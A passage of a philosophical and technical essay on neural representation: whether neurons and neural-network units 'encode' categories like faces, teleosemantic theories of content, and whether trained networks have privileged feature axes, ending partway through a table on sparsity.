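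Brette accepts that light has to become an electrical signal before an animal can respond to it, and that it makes sense to ask how noisy or redundant that signal is. But he does not accept that perception as a whole is communication between the world and the brain. The brain does not turn its activity back into angles or faces the way a decoder turns a signal back into the original message. Shannon's sender and receiver have also agreed on a code beforehand, whereas an animal has access to only one end of the channel. As Brette notes in *What is computational neuroscience?*, the animal could never learn from the activity itself that something other than the usual cause had produced it.

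The commentators Mirski and Bickhard argue that this leads to a regress. An encoding needs an interpreter who already knows both the encoding and what it stands for, but that knowledge is what a theory of the mind is supposed to explain. Rahnev raises the same problem for the claim that brains literally calculate with Bayes' theorem. Such a brain would already have to know the set of possible stimuli and how likely each stimulus is to produce each response, yet it has to learn both.

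Category boundaries help define the set of possible stimuli. Brette asks whether a category such as "trees" exists in the world, ready for transmission to the brain, or whether the mind constructs it. He argues that the metaphor of communication is unproductive if the mind constructs the category. The same doubt applies to "face". An experimenter who sorts photographs into faces and other things builds that category into the experiment before recording any spikes.

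A cell's activity can correlate with a category without encoding it. The heart's spiking cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, but few people would say that they encode running speed. Schultz and Gava, who defend neural codes, agree that this analysis would not be reasonable. Brette replies that they never explain what makes an analysis reasonable, and that their definition of a neural code, the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity, doesn't help.

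Brette's positive view supports observer-relativity less than these arguments suggest. He holds that animals perceive things in terms of what they can do with them, within an *Umwelt*, biologists' term for the world as it matters to an animal. He illustrates this with a children's book in which a frog takes a potty for a bathtub, a dog takes it for a bowl and a mouse takes it for a slide. These categories are relative to the animal, and a scientist could be wrong about them. Brette's arguments therefore support the claim that "encodes faces" reflects the experimenter's categories, but not the claim that an animal has no categories of its own.

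### Doubts about codes and doubts about a unique division

Brette accepts the idea of representation, although several commentators thought he rejected it and others wished he had. A cat can hear a click that lasts a tenth of a millisecond and then look toward its source. The sound has stopped by then, so the cat is responding to an abstract property, the position of the source. He is willing to call this representation, but he thinks the evidence concerns what the whole cat can do. Borrowing a distinction that Rahnev applied to Bayesian theories, he says that such evidence shows only that the animal behaves *as if* its brain contained the relevant variables, not that a neuron's firing rate is one of them.

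Thomson and Piccinini (2018) take nearly the opposite position in *Neural Representations Observed*. They argue that experimental neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, so we don't need to debate whether theory gives us reason to posit them. Even if they are right, an experimenter observing a representation must still decide whether to describe it as representing faces or whole faces.

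Williams and colleagues accept that networks represent things but argue against another assumption, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They find it in surveys of interpretability research that describe the goal as finding a network's true features or carving the network at its joints. The assumption affects how researchers interpret sparse autoencoders, which divide the same activations more or less finely depending on their settings. Researchers would see this variation as a failure only if they expected one of the divisions to be the true one.

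Biologists work without that expectation. They study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and an activity they treat as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the level below. A neuron's firing, for example, depends on the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that neither level is more real than the other, and that which one matters depends largely on the aims of the research. Controlling a language model's outputs may require a different division from detecting deception. Their position is a form of *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another, each suited to a different aim. On this view, a good division supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

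The comparison with biology supports pluralism about parts better than pluralism about content. A description of a neuron and a description of its ion channels can both be true of the same event, because the channels are part of the neuron. "Face" and "whole face", however, are competing answers to the question of what one cell represents. Williams and colleagues treat that question separately and leave it open. They also describe a vehicle as something whose function is to encode content, which suggests that the system, and not just the researcher, helps determine that content. Their pluralism leads to the view that content is relative to the observer only if one also assumes that attributing content is just a way of predicting and controlling a network, an assumption many philosophers of mind would reject.

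Brette also objects to explanation by parts, which puts him further from the pluralists. He argues that the idea of a code encourages people to think in chains of cause and effect, although the parts of a brain act on each other in loops. The commentators Barack and Jaegle answered that simple links between pairs of elements are compatible with a system that is circular overall. Brette responds with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two would turn, but all three together are stuck, and no study of the pairs will explain why. A pluralist could take this as a reason to describe the whole arrangement as well as the pairs.

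### Relative but not arbitrary

A train may move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to a passenger in her seat. Once people have chosen what to measure the speed against, they can't choose the speed. The same is true of the probability of a category given a firing. In World A, "face" and "whole face" had different probabilities, but anyone who asked about the same category and the same inputs would get the same answer.

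Judging a theory by how well it serves a purpose doesn't make its success a matter of opinion either. Brette describes an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. The boss arrives early, always finds a space, and tells the employees who complain to get up earlier. His theory that people who arrive early find a space predicts who will park, and any single employee who acts on it will benefit. If everyone acts on it, two people will still have nowhere to park. The theory is good enough for one employee planning her morning but useless for redesigning the car park, and both results depend on the number of spaces, whatever anyone thinks of the theory. A pluralist who judges a division into categories by the control it gives therefore has to say which interventions count.

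Rathkopf argues that even the choice of categories can have a factual basis. He imagines a nocturnal animal with one sensory neuron and one motor neuron. The surroundings are bright half the time, dusky a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. The sensory neuron has a different state for each, so it carries 1.5 bits about the light. If the motor neuron cannot distinguish the dusk state from the dark state, Rathkopf prefers to count the two as one state, which leaves exactly 1 bit, rather than say that the sensory neuron still transmits 1.5 bits and some of that information is wasted.

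He calls the part that drops out an *idle correlation*. It is real and may even be causal, but nothing in the animal uses it. For example, wind moves the hair on a person's head, but no mechanism in the body uses this correlation, whereas crickets detect predators by the way air moves the hairs on their legs. The amount of information is then relative to a receiver, but the receiver is a mechanism that biologists can find and examine.

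Rathkopf's main real example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that researchers estimate transmits 81 bits per second. To get such an estimate, they measure how much the neuron's activity varies across many different stimuli, then subtract how much it varies when they repeat the same one. The experimenter has to choose the stimuli, and here the fly's anatomy and behaviour guide the choice. Lesion experiments have linked H1 to horizontal motion across the eye, and H1 connects to cells that help turn the fly left or right in flight, so vertical stripes are sensible stimuli. Rathkopf allows that a neuron with several functions might have no single correct rate. Face cells lie much further from the muscles than H1 does, so their function is unlikely to be as easy to identify.

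His model also makes the regress less of a problem. The motor neuron treats two states alike simply by reacting the same way to both, which requires no knowledge of light or of the code. A receiver can therefore have a set of possible signals without containing an interpreter. But the motor neuron only groups the sensory neuron's *states*, and this doesn't determine how to describe the outside world. If owls hunted the animal only in dim light, the same grouping would fit "dim" and "owls nearby" equally well, and the model uses levels of light because Rathkopf chose them.

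### Can a pluralist call a label false?

Even if a label is right only for a purpose, it can still be false and not just unhelpful. In a hypothetical example, researchers test a unit in a language model on edited French and on English, and label it "French". Later they test it on French typed without accents and on Spanish passages that contain accented letters.

| Passages, 1,000 of each | Passages on which the unit is active |
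|---|---|
| Edited French, with accents | 950 |
| English, without accents | 20 |
| French typed without accents | 200 |
| Spanish, with accents | 900 |

On the first two kinds of passage, the labels "French" and "accented letters" make the same predictions about whether the unit will be active, and both are correct 96.5% of the time. On the last two kinds, "French" is correct 15% of the time and "accented letters" 85%.

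A pluralist can consistently say that the unit does not respond to French as such. The label leads to wrong predictions about text in general, whoever is asking and for whatever reason. It remains accurate for edited French and English, so an archivist who sorts newspapers in those two languages could keep using it. The researchers' mistake was not stating the range of inputs the label covered. Williams and colleagues want divisions to support prediction and intervention across different research contexts, and a label that works on only one set of inputs does badly by that standard.

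An observer's purpose matters more when no label is perfect. "Accented letters" is wrong about 300 of the last 2,000 passages, and a longer description might be wrong about fewer. The errors each description makes can be counted, but how many are worth accepting for a shorter description depends on what the observer needs it for. An archivist and an engineer who wants to modify the unit could reasonably accept different numbers of errors.

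Brette gives a real example of a label that failed. Humans and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the two ears. Neuroscientists found cells in the lateral superior olive, a region of the brainstem, whose firing rates rose or fell steadily with this difference. For several decades they agreed that the region's neurons encoded the difference by subtracting the loudness at one ear from the loudness at the other. A few noticed that the cells were also sensitive to the sound's timing, overall level and spectrum, which are the kind of variables that belong in Θ, but the label stayed in use.

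In 2018 Franken and colleagues reported that earlier experimenters had mistaken interneurons for principal neurons, the cells that send signals on to other areas. The experimenters had missed the principal neurons because these fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. Brette calls the standard account a fiction that the idea of neural coding had encouraged. The case is weaker evidence against coding in general, since better recordings exposed the error and a different code might describe the principal neurons. It shows that some mistakes about labels have nothing to do with the observer's purposes. The old measurements may still describe the interneurons well, but they are not measurements of the principal neurons, whatever categories the observer chooses.

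## The view that use by the rest of the system fixes the boundary

Other neurons react to some of a cell's firing rates and not to others, and their reactions may or may not help the animal. On the view that use fixes the boundary, these facts determine whether the cell represents faces in general or only whole faces. A scientist could therefore choose a label that suits her purposes perfectly and still be wrong about what the cell represents.

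### Two readers of one cell

The imaginary cell from earlier usually fires 40 spikes a second for whole faces, 15 for partial faces and 3 for other things. Suppose two other cells receive its spikes. One reacts when the rate is above 10 and turns the monkey's eyes towards the source, which is useful whenever another monkey is there. The other reacts when the rate is above 25 and helps the monkey judge an expression, which requires a visible mouth. Philosophers call a part of a system that reacts to a signal a *consumer* or *receiver*. A plainer word is *reader*.

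Real cells are noisy, so some inputs will produce unusual rates. The table shows how the two readers would react to five inputs.

| Input | Spikes per second | Reader with a cutoff of 10 | Reader with a cutoff of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 40 | Reacts, correctly | Reacts, correctly |
| Whole face in shadow | 20 | Reacts, correctly | Silent, wrongly |
| Face with the mouth covered | 15 | Reacts, correctly | Silent, correctly |
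| The same, brightly lit | 30 | Reacts, correctly | Reacts, wrongly |
| Chair with a face-like pattern | 12 | Reacts, wrongly | Silent, correctly |

Three of the inputs each cause an error in only one of the two readers. The natural description of the cell's content would be "face" if it had only the first reader and "whole face" if it had only the second. If it has both, this view gives it two contents, one for each reader.

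The cutoffs alone do not produce this result, because whether a reaction is correct depends on what it is for. If the second reader also just turned the eyes, its reaction to the brightly lit face would be correct, and its failure to react at 15 spikes would be a mistake. The same problem arose earlier with the nocturnal animal, whose signal fitted both "dim" and "owls nearby". To solve it, a theory has to explain what a reaction is for without appealing to what an observer wants from it.

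### Functions from selection

Theories that use biological functions to determine what something represents are called *teleosemantic*. Most of them define a thing's function by its history. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample that Wright later accepted. A man grips a pole, his grip lets electricity run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. The current explains why he is still holding on, but nobody would call it the function of his grip.

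Later theorists therefore require a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart that cannot pump still has this function, so we can say it is failing. Teleosemantics explains false representation in a similar way. A state can have the function of occurring when a face is present and still occur when there is no face.

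### What made the reader succeed

Ruth Millikan published the best-known version in 1984. On her account, a signal represents whatever had to be the case, on past occasions, for its reader's response to do its job. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, illustrates this with honeybees, which dance in the hive to direct other bees to nectar. Each dance pattern sends the bees to a different place. Flying there helped past hives survive only if there was nectar there, so the dance represents nectar at that place. Its content also includes an instruction to fly there.

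*Teleosemantics* applies the same analysis to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. On this analysis, a call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. The eagle call therefore can't mean "feathered animal", because looking up doesn't help a monkey if the animal is a dove.

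Millikan needs to exclude conditions that always hold from a signal's content. Gravity has to stay constant for any response to succeed, but no signal represents gravity. She therefore uses the *least detailed Normal explanation* of the reader's success, which mentions only the conditions that were especially relevant. "Normal" refers to how the reader did its job historically.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses dragonfly neurons that fire only when a small target moves in the right direction through the right part of the visual field. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. The motor system reads the neurons' signal. Artiga first assumes that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. On that assumption, the motor system's job is to catch a mosquito, and it succeeded in the past because a mosquito was there.

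The firing also depends on a pattern of light on the dragonfly's retina. But once the neurons have fired, the pattern contributes nothing to the catch, so it isn't part of the explanation or the content. This gives Millikan an answer to the distality problem.

### Function first or information first

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* gives information a larger role than Millikan does, but it uses "information" in a weak sense, in which a state carries information about every condition that is more likely given that state. From these conditions, Shea picks out the ones that explain how the system's behaviour became established, through evolution, learning or both.

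Shea's example is a rat in a maze. A *place cell*, which fires when the rat is at a certain location, takes part in the processing that sends the rat towards food. Its firing raises the probability that the rat is at that location. It also raises the probability that certain landmarks are at certain angles and, if the location has a little black dot on the floor, that the rat is at the dot. The rat reached the food because it set off in the right direction from the right place, and the reward reinforced the whole procedure. The dot helps explain this success only if we add that the dot makes the location likely. Shea therefore takes the cell to represent the location.

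Frances Egan objected that this makes the boundary depend on the observer again, because there are many true causal explanations and Shea prefers one kind. Shea replies that his rule picks out causes, and that whether something is a cause does not depend on who is asking. For example, the volume of everyday objects may increase with their mass, but a scale tips because of their mass.

Face cells lie many steps from the muscles, so a theory also has to cover states that have no direct effect on behaviour. Shea discusses a system in which some internal states track the colour of surfaces and others track local motion. Together they produce a state that tracks which way an object is moving, which lets the animal reach for it. The colour did not earn the animal its reward, so Shea gives the earlier states their contents by asking which conditions, combined in the way the system combines the states,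 make the tracked direction of motion more likely. On his account, we cannot work out what a face cell represents without working out the computation it belongs to.

Heemskerk reverses the order of function and information, using functions to narrow the candidates and then maxMI to choose among them. He argues that this is necessary because nobody could measure the information a neuron carries about every possible item. He does not derive functions from history either, but he argues that they still allow for misrepresentation.

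The order affects the result. Under maxMI, the same unit had different contents in Worlds A and B, but for Shea and Millikan, a change in the mix of inputs does not by itself change the content. The reader that judges expressions succeeded in the past when the mouth was visible, however rarely it was visible.

### The vehicle depends on use too

Shea argued in 2013 that even the division of a system into vehicles depends partly on things outside it. He imagined a device with two input screens that show blobs. The device cuts each blob into as many pieces as there are blobs on the other screen, then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each screen.

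Suppose the first screen shows two blobs with areas 3 and 6, and the second shows three blobs with areas 2, 4 and 6. Cutting gives six pieces from each screen, with total areas of 9 and 12. Merging them in pairs gives six blobs with a total area of 21. The device has multiplied 2 by 3 if we count blobs and added 9 to 12 if we measure area.

Shea argues that which of these the device computes depends on the task it is part of. A printer could use it to work out how much ink two patterns need, and a teacher could use it to show children how to multiply. For the printer, blobs of slightly different area are different vehicles, and the gaps between blobs are irrelevant. The gaps do matter for the teacher, but small differences in area don't. The blobs and their areas are real in both cases, so the task only selects among divisions the device already has.

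The two readers of the face cell are a simple example. Firing rates of 15 and 40 count as the same state for the first reader but as different states for the second, so we cannot tell from the cell alone where one vehicle ends and the next begins.

### The frog and the fly

The main objection to teleosemantics is that a history of success usually fits several contents. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, gives the standard example. The frog *Rana pipiens* shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move through its visual field, and where frogs live these are often flies. Some state inside the frog links seeing such a thing to snapping at it, and that state could represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing.

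An air gun pellet will also trigger the frog's tongue, but no frog has ever benefited from swallowing one, so selection rules out "pellet". It does not rule out "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because all three describe what the frog's ancestors caught when they snapped successfully. The philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that these candidates form a series, in which the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food.

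Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why appealing to selection cannot settle the choice between such candidates. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that makes it grab and eat every orange round thing nearby, most of which are peaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of every 100 orange round things are peaches, that eating a peach adds 10 units of fitness, and that eating anything else subtracts 2. If the mechanism is a detector of peaches, its 90 hits add 900 units and its 10 false alarms subtract 20, for a total of 880. If it is a detector of orange round things, it has 100 hits that add an average of 8.8 units each and no false alarms, so the total is again 880. The totals match because Democritus eats the same things under both descriptions, which differ only in whether the ten items that are not peaches count as false alarms or hits.

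The figures also show why people are drawn to each end of the series. The mechanism is right every time if it represents orange round things. If it represents peaches, it is right only 90% of the time, but being right is worth 10 units instead of 8.8. Neander prefers the first kind of content for simple creatures. She argues that nothing is wrong with a frog that snaps at a pellet, so it is odd to say that the frog has made an error. But the frog's state correlates even more reliably with the pattern of light on its retina than with small dark things, and few people want to say that the frog represents its own retina.

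Millikan prefers the second kind, which risks making contents too specific. Neander asks what a male hoverfly represents when he chases a female. Past chases left descendants only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. If the content includes everything that success required, he misrepresents a female who is about to be eaten by a bat. David Papineau tries to avoid this by counting only what the reader does on its own, which in the frog is to catch insects. Bergman replies that nothing else in the frog checks whether the insects are poisonous, so "non-poisonous insect" would still qualify.

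### The answers of Millikan, Martínez and Artiga

Millikan's emphasis on the system that reads the signal rules out the retina as what the signal represents, because digestion depends on the fly and not on the light that came from it. She has also replied to Neander that the content must be something the system producing the signal can detect. Martínez argues that such systems can detect even the over-specific conditions, in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs. Artiga objects that the fly's size, nutritional value and lack of poison all helped cause the frog's success, so the least detailed explanation has to mention all of them. Millikan's theory determines which object the state is about, but not which of the object's properties the state represents.

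Shea makes some progress by arguing that no frog survived because its food was black, just as no object tips the scales because of its volume. He concedes that it may be unclear whether frogs survived because their food was a fly or because it was a flying nutritious object. He also warns that the example is simpler than a real frog, in which an early visual signal usually serves several purposes. That would favour a content more like "little black thing".

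Martínez proposes to build the content out of the rival candidates instead of choosing between them. Being small, winged and nutritious go together in mosquitoes because of how mosquitoes develop and live. Some philosophers define a natural kind as a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Martínez starts with all the properties the detector has the function of indicating, finds the mechanism that keeps them together, and takes the smallest cluster that contains them all as the content. It has to be the smallest because clusters can sit inside larger ones. If the whole Earth regulated itself, as the Gaia hypothesis claims, the dragonfly might represent the Earth without this limit.

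Artiga raises two problems for this recipe. First, it includes no reader that would exclude the pattern of light on the retina, so the cluster includes that pattern too. Second, some properties that animals seem to represent, such as being red, may not belong to any cluster of this kind.

On his own theory, the property represented is the one on Millikan's list of candidates that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, has wings and is nutritious, but being small explains none of the other properties. Similarly, honeybees collect water to cool the hive, and they need it to be liquid and to evaporate. Being H₂O explains both properties, so the bee represents water.

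The theory's answer is less tidy without Artiga's simplifying assumption, because real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why an insect is nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, so the content becomes "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. Artiga finds this acceptable, since "bug" would be roughly right. He also has to assume that there is an objective fact about which explanation is best. His rule gives little help in choosing between "face" and "whole face", because being whole does not explain why something is a face in the way that a mosquito's biology explains why it has wings.

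Bergman thinks the search for a single answer is mistaken. He argues that what the frog's state represents may be indeterminate, much as many words are vague but still meaningful. His evidence is that specialists disagree about which answer a good theory should give, even before they compare theories. This is weak evidence, since people also disagree about questions that have definite answers. Bergman adds that states which take part in reasoning, such as human beliefs, can still have determinate contents, because their connections with other states further restrict what they represent. If he is right, use narrows the range of acceptable descriptions of what a face cell represents but need not reduce it to one.

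### Can a neuron be a reader?

The example of the two readers assumed that a single cell can be a reader. Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that it hardly can. She proposed that for a signal to have content about the world, its receiver must meet two conditions. It must be *competent*, meaning it can use the signals to get rewards from its environment, and it must have some *flexibility* in how it responds to a given signal.

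A neuron does poorly on both. The cell with a cutoff of 25 reacts in much the same way whenever its input is above 25, and it gains no food or safety by reacting. The monkey can respond to the same face by approaching, fleeing or ignoring it, and it does gain food and safety. Cao therefore concluded that signals between single neurons have very weak content at best. A neuron's firing may be closely correlated with events outside the body, but the receiver that can use the correlation is the whole organism, and any one group of neurons contributes only a small part of what the organism receives.

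If Cao is right, the next cell's cutoff shows which differences in firing the brain preserves, but not what the firing is about. This would weaken Shea's approach less than the simple two-reader picture, because Shea ties the contents of internal states to the success of the whole system and does not need each neuron to be a competent receiver. But it would still be a mistake to expect a precise content from one cell and the cells it connects to.

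### Training in place of selection

In an artificial network, training takes the place of selection. It gradually changes the strengths of the connections to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Shea includes what a system has been trained to do among the facts that can give its states content. Several teleosemanticists also allow functions to come from learning, and Justin Garson has argued that selection can consist in keeping some things and discarding others, without copying. Selection of this kind fits the training of a single network better than natural selection does.

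Training differs from natural selection in that engineers choose the examples and decide what counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleosemantics needs a selection process without intentions behind it, since it aims to explain how intentions and other thoughts get their contents. A network's functions, however, may derive partly from the engineers' purposes, as a screwdriver's function does. This would be a serious problem for showing that networks have content of their own. It is less serious for drawing boundaries, because content that derives from the engineers could still be "face" rather than "whole face".

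In an artificial network, later layers read a unit's activation, and researchers can inspect their cutoffs directly. Suppose that a unit's activation is 40 for a face, 15 for a partial face and 3 for a chair. One later unit subtracts 10 from this activation, another subtracts 25, and both turn negative results into zero. The first then gets 30, 5 and 0, while the second gets 15, 0 and 0 and so treats partial faces like chairs. In practice, a later unit adds up the activations of many earlier units, so its effective cutoff for any one of them depends on the rest. Cao's doubts also apply here, because a later unit gets no rewards of its own and training scores only the output of the whole network.

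Williams and colleagues report that a requirement of use has already influenced research on language models. Some researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement it had read was true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. Later researchers responded by changing the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly, but this method has its own difficulties.

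The frog's problem returns when two properties never come apart in the training data. Suppose that engineers train a network to sort 10,000 photographs, of which 2,000 show faces, all of them upright. Training reduces the average error,

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat{y}_i,y_i),$$

where *N* is the number of photographs, *ŷᵢ* is the network's output for photograph *i*, *yᵢ* is the correct label and *ℓ* measures how far apart they are. No upside-down face appears anywhere in this sum. A network that would recognise one and a network that would not can therefore have exactly the same error, and a unit's contribution to reducing the error fits "face" and "upright face" equally well.

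Researchers can test whether the trained network's unit responds to an upside-down face, but the result would not settle what the unit represents. If the unit stays inactive, one theorist can say that it represents faces and has missed one, and another can say that it represents upright faces and correctly stayed inactive. Theorists likewise agree that the frog responds to pellets but disagree about what that response represents.

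Causal facts can sometimes distinguish between properties that always occurred together. Take the earlier unit that was active on edited French and, in later tests, on Spanish with accented letters. Suppose its language model had learned only from edited French and English, and that later layers use the unit to make French words more likely as the next word. During training, the next word was French because the passage was in French. The accents were only a sign of this, like the black dot on the floor of the maze. Shea's test would then favour "French" as the content, and the unit's activity on 900 of the 1,000 Spanish passages would count as error. "Accented letters" would still be the better label for predicting when the unit will be active. Neander's approach would probably favour that label too, since the unit is doing what training made it able to do.

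The causal test does not help when one category lies inside the other. If all the French in the training text had accents, "French" and "French with accents" explain the network's success about equally well, just as "fly" and "flying nutritious object" do for the frog.

Engineers, unlike biologists, can add the missing cases and train again. But the new network has a different history, so the functions of its units do not show what the old network's units represented. A few exceptions in the original data may not settle the question either. If 2 of the 2,000 faces had been upside down, a network that missed both would have been wrong on only 0.02% of the photographs. Martínez's definition of function requires "a sufficient number" of past successes, which leaves open whether two would be enough.

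## The view that a network has a true set of features

Realists about features hold that a trained network has a definite set of features, and that a unit or direction represents the feature it corresponds to. On this view, any other label is wrong, whatever its purpose. But the same activations can be written as sums of directions from many different sets, so realists have to explain what makes one set the true one.

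Some people who hold this view take the units themselves to be the true features, because many layers process each unit separately. Others expect the true features to lie along directions that may not match any single unit, and look for those directions in the statistics of the activations.

### Why a linear layer has no special axes

The earlier example had a layer of two units that carried "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" along diagonal directions. Suppose instead that each feature starts on its own unit. A French text without a dog produces the activation (1, 0), an English text about a dog produces (0, 1), and a French text about a dog produces (1, 1). If we rotate all three activations by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41).

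Both units are now polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, and the distance between any two texts is the same as before. If the next layer is linear, we can build the reverse rotation into its weights, and the network's output won't change.

There is a similar freedom in how we describe a single, unaltered network. Let *f* be the list of feature values and *W* the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that the activation is *h* = *Wf*. For any invertible matrix *R*, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo,

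$$h = Wf = (WR)(R^{-1}f).$$

The columns of *WR* are a new set of directions, and *R*⁻¹*f* lists the new values. If each feature starts on its own unit and *R* is the 45-degree rotation, the new values are 0.71 × (French + dog) and 0.71 × (dog − French). *R* doesn't have to be a rotation, and another choice gives "French minus dog" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (1, 1).

Each description reconstructs every activation exactly, so reconstruction alone gives no reason to prefer "French" and "dog". For a purely linear layer, the function the network computes gives no reason either, because one can transform the layer by any invertible matrix and compensate in the adjacent layer without changing the network's output for any input, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

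### What a nonlinearity changes

A function such as the ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis because it acts on each unit separately, so a rotation before it can change the result. In the rotated code, an English text with the dog feature at strength 2 has the activation (−1.41, 1.41). The ReLU turns this into (0, 1.41), which is also the activation of the French text about a dog, so later layers receive the same input for both texts. In the original code, the two texts have the activations (0, 2) and (1, 1), which the ReLU does not change.

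Very little freedom remains in choosing the units. We can swap two units along with their connections, or, with a ReLU, double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. Neither change affects what a unit represents. A unit that represents faces still does so if it is third on the list instead of fifth, or if its activation is twice as large.

However, a nonlinearity in the design may make no difference for the inputs the network receives. If we added 2 to both units in the rotated code before the ReLU, every activation in the example would be positive and the layer would behave like a linear one. Bürgin and colleagues found a related effect in networks designed so that their units differ from one another. A unit with no connection to one pixel can compute the same thing as a unit that has that connection, if nearby pixels predict the missing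 one.

A privileged axis may also carry more than one feature. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights can place several features close to the same unit, and a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. The nonlinearity explains why the unit axes matter to the computation, but a realist who claims that each unit represents one feature also needs evidence that training aligns individual features with individual units.

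### How training can favour some axes

A few dimensions of a transformer's residual stream have activations far larger than the rest, although nothing in the stream's design obviously favours its unit axes. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah suggested in 2023 that these outliers come from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

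The usual optimiser, Adam, scales the change in each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, which measures how fast the error changes with the weight. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, and it would make the same change if we did the calculation in rotated axes. On its first step, Adam changes both weights by the same amount. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients are 2.83 and −1.41, and Adam again makes two changes of equal size, but in the original axes these changes move only the first weight. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when rotating the axes has no effect on the error.

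*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this explanation with a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in a rotated basis, and the outlier activations almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that rotating the training basis removes the outliers without harming performance, whereas the *Primer* reports that deleting the outlier dimensions harms it significantly. These results are compatible because rotating the basis moves the information to other axes, while deleting the dimensions destroys it. An axis can therefore stand out because of how Adam works, so its large activations are not evidence that it carries one meaningful feature.

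### Do different systems share the same axes?

If individual units are what truly carry a network's representations, similar units should appear in systems that developed separately. Many standard comparisons between brains and networks can't test this. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out that these methods analyse the geometry of a whole population's activity and ignore how individual neurons are tuned. For example, measures based on the distances between activations give the same result after any rotation of the activation space.

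According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Khosla and colleagues compared the axes directly and found that the unit axes of sensory cortex and of artificial networks for vision and hearing match across systems better than randomly rotated axes do. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks also have units selective for particular classes, although they have no information about the importance of those classes. This counts against explaining face-selective cells by the importance of faces to people and monkeys. The paper instead hypothesizes that such axes help a network perform its task because the nonlinearity has already broken the rotational symmetry.

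De Varda and colleagues extended the test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They distinguished the claim that the same axes recur in independent systems from the claim that an axis matches something interpretable, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers can test the first claim without interpreting any axis.

To test the first claim, they gave the models 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the axes of one model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The difference was small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models.

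They found the same pattern when they matched the models' units to recordings from the language areas of human brains. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For interpretable features, including grammaticality and how pleasant a word's meaning is, the reduction averaged between 0.018 and 0.054, depending on the task.

The researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched better than the original axes for every model and every target, and by a wide margin when the targets were other models or interpretable features. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks worked about as well as a separate rotation for each task. This counts against the idea that the units of the residual stream are the true features. A unit is more informative than a random direction, but most of the relevant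 structure lies along other directions.

Most of the advantage of the unit axes develops during training. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer may strengthen the connections from a few MLP units to one dimension of the residual stream, which would then take on their tuning. The effect of the MLP units' nonlinearity could therefore spread to the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity of its own.

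The case for units is stronger in vision than in language models. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes of sensory cortex and of vision networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. It is therefore more reasonable to treat a face cell as a representational vehicle in its own right than to treat a residual-stream unit as one. But we can't infer from this result whether the cell represents faces or whole faces, because two brains with matching cells would score high in either case.

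### How sparsity breaks the tie

In the other version of realism, the true features lie in the structure of the activations rather than in individual units. Whether such structure exists depends on how the feature values vary. Suppose that two features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Plotted along perpendicular directions, the activations form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data would reveal the original directions.

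Most properties of text are absent from most texts, so the cloud has a different shape. Among 1,000 texts in the rotated code, where French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and dogs along (−0.71, 0.71), nearly all those with either feature lie on one of two arms at right angles. The table compares a description along the feature directions with one along the unit axes.

| Texts | Number | Nonzero values: feature directions | Nonzero values: unit axes | Sum of absolute values: feature directions | Sum of absolute values: unit axes |
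|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 127.3 |
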